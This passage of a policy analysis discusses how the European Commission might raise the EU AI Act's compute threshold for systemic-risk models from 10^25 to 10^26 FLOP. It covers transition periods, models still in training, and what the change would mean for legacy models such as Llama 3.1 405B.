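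The three months would give the Commission time to keep a popular or unusually capable model under supervision. The Commission might not be able to put all of this in a delegated act, because such an act can't release a model from supervision if it still has high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a). It could put the rest in the Guidelines, since providers can rely on precise assurances from the Commission.

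The rule should also cover models still in training. Otherwise, a company that notified a planned run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP a month earlier would have to prepare for duties that are about to end. If the Commission lowered the threshold instead, providers would need time to assess models that had been on the market for years without the extra duties.

If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP took effect before 2 August 2027, Meta would probably never have to comply with the extra duties for Llama 3.1 405B. Other providers of legacy models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are in the same position. Until the Commission announces whether it intends to act, they have to decide whether to pay for a full risk assessment that a delegated act could make unnecessary.
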